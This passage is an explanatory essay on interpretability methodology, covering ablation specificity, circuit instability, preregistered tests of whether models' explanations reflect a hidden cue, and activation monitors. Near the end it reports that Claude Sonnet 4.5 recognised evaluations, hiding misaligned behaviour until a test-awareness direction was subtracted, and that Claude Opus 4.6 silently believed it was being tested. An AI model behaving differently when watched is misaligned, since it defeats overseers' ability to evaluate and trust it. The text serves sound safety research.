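- The researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about.

More data helps only with the first problem, and random networks help mainly with the last. The paper describes the third as the most fundamental, because redundant pathways can each produce the behaviour on their own.

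### Specificity and well-formed output

Removing the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits would destroy every behaviour of a language model. The matrix is necessary for all of them, but it would be strange to call it the mechanism for any one. A specificity test catches this mistake by measuring a second behaviour after the same ablation.

A double dissociation is a stronger test, which also requires a component whose removal damages only the second behaviour. With a single component, removal may damage one task and spare the other because the first is more fragile. General damage could reduce accuracy on a hard task from 60% to 50% and leave an easy one at 99%, even though both tasks use the component equally. When researchers removed whole subspaces from the recurrent networks that judge motion and colour, they found a double dissociation.

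Finding a second task of similar difficulty takes work, and the result depends on which task the researcher chooses. A component that both tasks share will fail the test because it isn't specific to either one, but it may still be necessary for both.

A related check is whether the network still produces meaningful output after an ablation. If the ablation makes a model write nonsense, its accuracy falls on every task, and the drop is not evidence about a particular mechanism. Recording the share of valid answers and the loss on unrelated text takes little extra work. The experiments on truth features in Gemma passed this check, so removing the features had changed which answers the model chose without impairing its ability to answer.

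Checking whether an answer is well-formed can expose severe damage from an intervention, but it can't show that the intervention was harmless. A well-formed answer can still come from an abnormal process, such as a patch that acts through a dormant pathway.

### Variation across inputs and settings

A component's effect is usually measured as an average over inputs, but it can vary greatly from one input to another. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt in a set of IOI prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, increased the variation relative to the mean, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

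They conclude that a finite sample is an unreliable basis for identifying a stable circuit. The spread alone doesn't establish this. The standard error of an average over 100 independent prompts is a tenth of the standard deviation, so 100 prompts would determine the average exact effect of a typical connection to within about 5%. The spread matters more if the claim is about individual prompts, or if many connections have such similar averages that small errors change which of them enter the circuit.

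Méloux and colleagues therefore also measured how much whole circuits vary. They created 100 *bootstrap* samples by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and repeated the circuit search on each sample. In other conditions they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on up to three tasks. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

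| Change between searches | Overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sets of prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of seven connections would have an overlap of 0.56 if they shared five. The bootstrap caused more variation than new prompts did, which is odd because a new set of prompts is also a new sample. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual connections are to sampling noise. Another possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts, since drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the originals on average.

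The search settings sometimes had an even larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, yet they had only three connections in common, an overlap of 0.086.

Many of the circuits may have done almost nothing, so these figures are less damaging to circuit research than they seem. On IOI, five of the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections in the same Llama model, and each of the five gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. Their error rates could be identical because nearly everything in the model was ablated. Comparing the circuits with an empty one would have tested this. The Pythia circuits for repeated sequences are better evidence of instability, since most of them worked well but still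 shared much less than half of their connections.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits overlap and how much their error varies under the bootstrap, as well as the effect of other settings and replacement values. They acknowledge that their overlap measure gives every connection equal weight, which could hide a stable core. The bootstrap takes little compute when the researcher can reuse stored activations, but it can only resample prompts already collected.

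Held-out inputs expose a different error, which comes from using the same data to choose a component and to measure its effect. Even components chosen from noise tend to look effective on the data used to choose them. Splitting the prompts into two groups leaves fewer for each estimate, which makes the estimates somewhat less precise. If both groups come from the same template, a component that matters only for that template will still pass the check.

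### A decision rule fixed in advance

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) combines several of these checks to study how language models explain their own answers. A model's explanation of an answer it has already given may depend on what caused the answer, or the model may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone.

Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this cue made three models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. These low rates don't show that the cue had no effect on the explanations, because a cue can influence an explanation without appearing in it.

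Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue's influence inside the models. Each kind of evidence had its own control, which contained no information about the cue's identity or contained a different cue:

| Evidence of influence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | random components of the same type and layer | the chosen components had 1.85 times the effect, below the required 2 |
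| Patching activations from the answering run alters the explanation run | activations from a run with a different cue | shifts of 0.194 and 0.189, almost the same |
| A direction predicts which option the cue named, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 | a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | in the model with the largest effect, editing the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it |

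In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced most of the effect without correct information about the cue. Random directions that matched the usual pattern of the activations had a reliably smaller effect than the real direction, so a researcher who used only this second control would have concluded that the explanation depended on the cue.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the rule for a positive result before looking at the test data. Three conditions had to hold:

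1. The real direction's effect had to differ reliably from zero.
2. The control had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
3. The control's own effect had to stay within 10% of the effect of actually changing the cue.

The layer for the intervention also had to be chosen in advance, based on how well the cue could be read there. Choosing the layer after seeing where the intervention worked best would have made a chance success much more likely.

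None of the three main models met the rule. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it in one test, but the real and control directions changed the activations by different amounts. Changing the cue also altered both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and both problems instead of revising the rule afterwards.

By this standard, a failed test means only that influence has not been established, which is the right conclusion here. The interventions changed one direction at one position, but the cue remained in the prompt, where later parts of the model could still access it. This resembles removing A while B is present. A failed test is therefore better evidence that certain methods cannot prove influence than that the influence is absent.

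Setting the rule in advance reduces flexibility, and choosing the thresholds still requires judgement. Researchers also need some freedom to explore before they know what to test. Eftekharizadeh allowed for this by developing the methods on separate data, and replaced an early version that failed on that data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts hypothesis-generating work from its statistical requirements.

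### Networks with known mechanisms

All of these checks depend on the method working as intended. Researchers can test this directly by applying the method to a network whose mechanism is already known and comparing the result with that mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an example network whose input is 0 or 1. Two components, P and Q, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a circuit is defined as the components that remain after the others are set to zero, then {P}, {Q} and {P, Q} all reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {P} and {Q} tied, and no rule that treats P and Q equally could choose between them, because they are interchangeable.

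Setting P to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real network's output 1. The circuit {Q} omits P and predicts 0, so this intervention rules it out. Setting Q to 1 likewise rules out {P}. Only {P, Q} predicts the output correctly under every such intervention. The paper recommends that experimenters who have tested only ordinary behaviour report that either pathway would suffice, instead of presenting one as the explanation.

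It is obvious which intervention to try in this network, but finding the right one is an open problem in larger networks, where a pathway may act as a substitute only in certain contexts. Success on a small network is therefore a minimum requirement for a method. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method on an unknown mechanism if it can't find a simple known one.

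Compiled networks, models trained to use a particular circuit and models with planted pathways provide more realistic tests. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests attribution graphs in a similar way, on a mechanism that earlier work had described. However, the reference answer can be wrong for the chosen replacement value, as it was when three search methods seemed to fail on a compiled network.

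Another option is a *model organism*, a model trained to have a certain behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, value these models because researchers can study a behaviour with a known ground truth. But the training doesn't establish which components produce the behaviour. A model organism can therefore test whether a method discovers the hidden goal, but testing claims about necessary components requires a network with a known mechanism.

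### The checks applied to A, B, C and D

Some checks need small additions to the four-part example. For the specificity check, suppose the network has a second output, D × tanh(4F), where F carries a separate input. For the comparison with an untrained network, suppose random numbers replace the multipliers in the formula, while A, B and C still copy X. For the held-out check, suppose again that B is 0 on 2% of inputs.

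| Check | Mistake it exposes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement of the claim | D is necessary, so it must carry information about X | the score is 0 with D at zero, but 0.9993 with D at its mean |
| Noising and denoising | A contributes almost nothing | with B at zero, restoring A raises the score from 0 to 0.964 |
| Joint removal | the network needs neither A nor B | without both, the score is 0 |
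| Varying the dose | A and C are alike | at the value −X, A lowers the score to 0 and C leaves it unchanged |
| Untrained network | C must matter because X can be read from it perfectly | X is just as readable from C when the multipliers are random |
| Specificity | D is the mechanism for following X | setting D to zero also eliminates the second output |
| Well-formed output | without D, the network chooses the wrong answer | the output is 0, which is neither of its usual answers |
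| Held-out inputs and uncertainty | A is not needed on any input | a sample of 30 inputs has a 55% chance of missing every case where A is needed |
| Refuting result fixed in advance | a cut-off chosen afterwards can make A necessary or not | without A, the score of 0.964 passes a cut-off of 0.9 but fails one of 0.97 |
| Known mechanism | ranking by R² finds the components that matter | C gets 100% and D gets 0% |

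For the held-out check, a sample of about 150 inputs would reduce the chance of missing these cases to 5%.

### When necessity is not needed

A monitor only has to detect something reliably. C would be a perfect monitor of X, although removing it has no effect on the output. It would be useless for a repair, because changing it does not change the output, and it would be the wrong component to cite to explain why the output was positive. It would also be an unreliable monitor of the output, because if A and B stopped working, C would still follow X but the output would not. The best evidence for a monitor is therefore its error rate on new inputs, especially inputs on which the usual correlation might fail to hold.

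Nanda, Engels and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argue that useful work often requires only partial understanding. Their team has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and prefers to judge research by its results on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as making future AI systems safe. They also doubt that some of the usual evidence is informative, because self-repair makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret and it is unclear whether a slightly lower reconstruction error makes an SAE more useful.

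Their main example is an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had no detailed account of how the model recognises tests.

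This was a practical success, but it still involved a causal claim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help, as would checking that the model kept its other abilities. They also recommend testing explanations with falsifiable predictions. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

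*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change by Anthropic's interpretability team, from decomposing models completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need monitors that read the activations directly. Another is that they need to investigate why models have misbehaved.

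Monitoring a model and investigating its behaviour require different evidence. A monitor can rely on a correlate, but investigators often need to find which factors led a model to act as it did. Showing that the model represented a fact when it acted does not show that it would have acted differently without that representation.

The distinction between sensitivity and necessity matters for methods that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions helped the researchers find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions,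 they confirmed their findings with other methods.

Critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. The commentary *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measures of practical success crowd out understanding, and that a model trained to describe activations may invent thoughts the monitored model never had. Another critic's comment on the DeepMind team's post objects that concentrating on work with foreseeable benefits discourages curiosity-driven research, which has often led to major scientific advances.

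*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as tools for particular purposes, but points out that a test of usefulness can produce false positives if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty. Someone building a monitor therefore does not need evidence that a component is necessary, but does need to test the monitor on held-out inputs and compare it with simpler methods. Someone repairing a model also needs to show that the intervention changes the intended behaviour and leaves others intact. Removing components together is essential when claiming that the model could not have produced the behaviour without a certain component.
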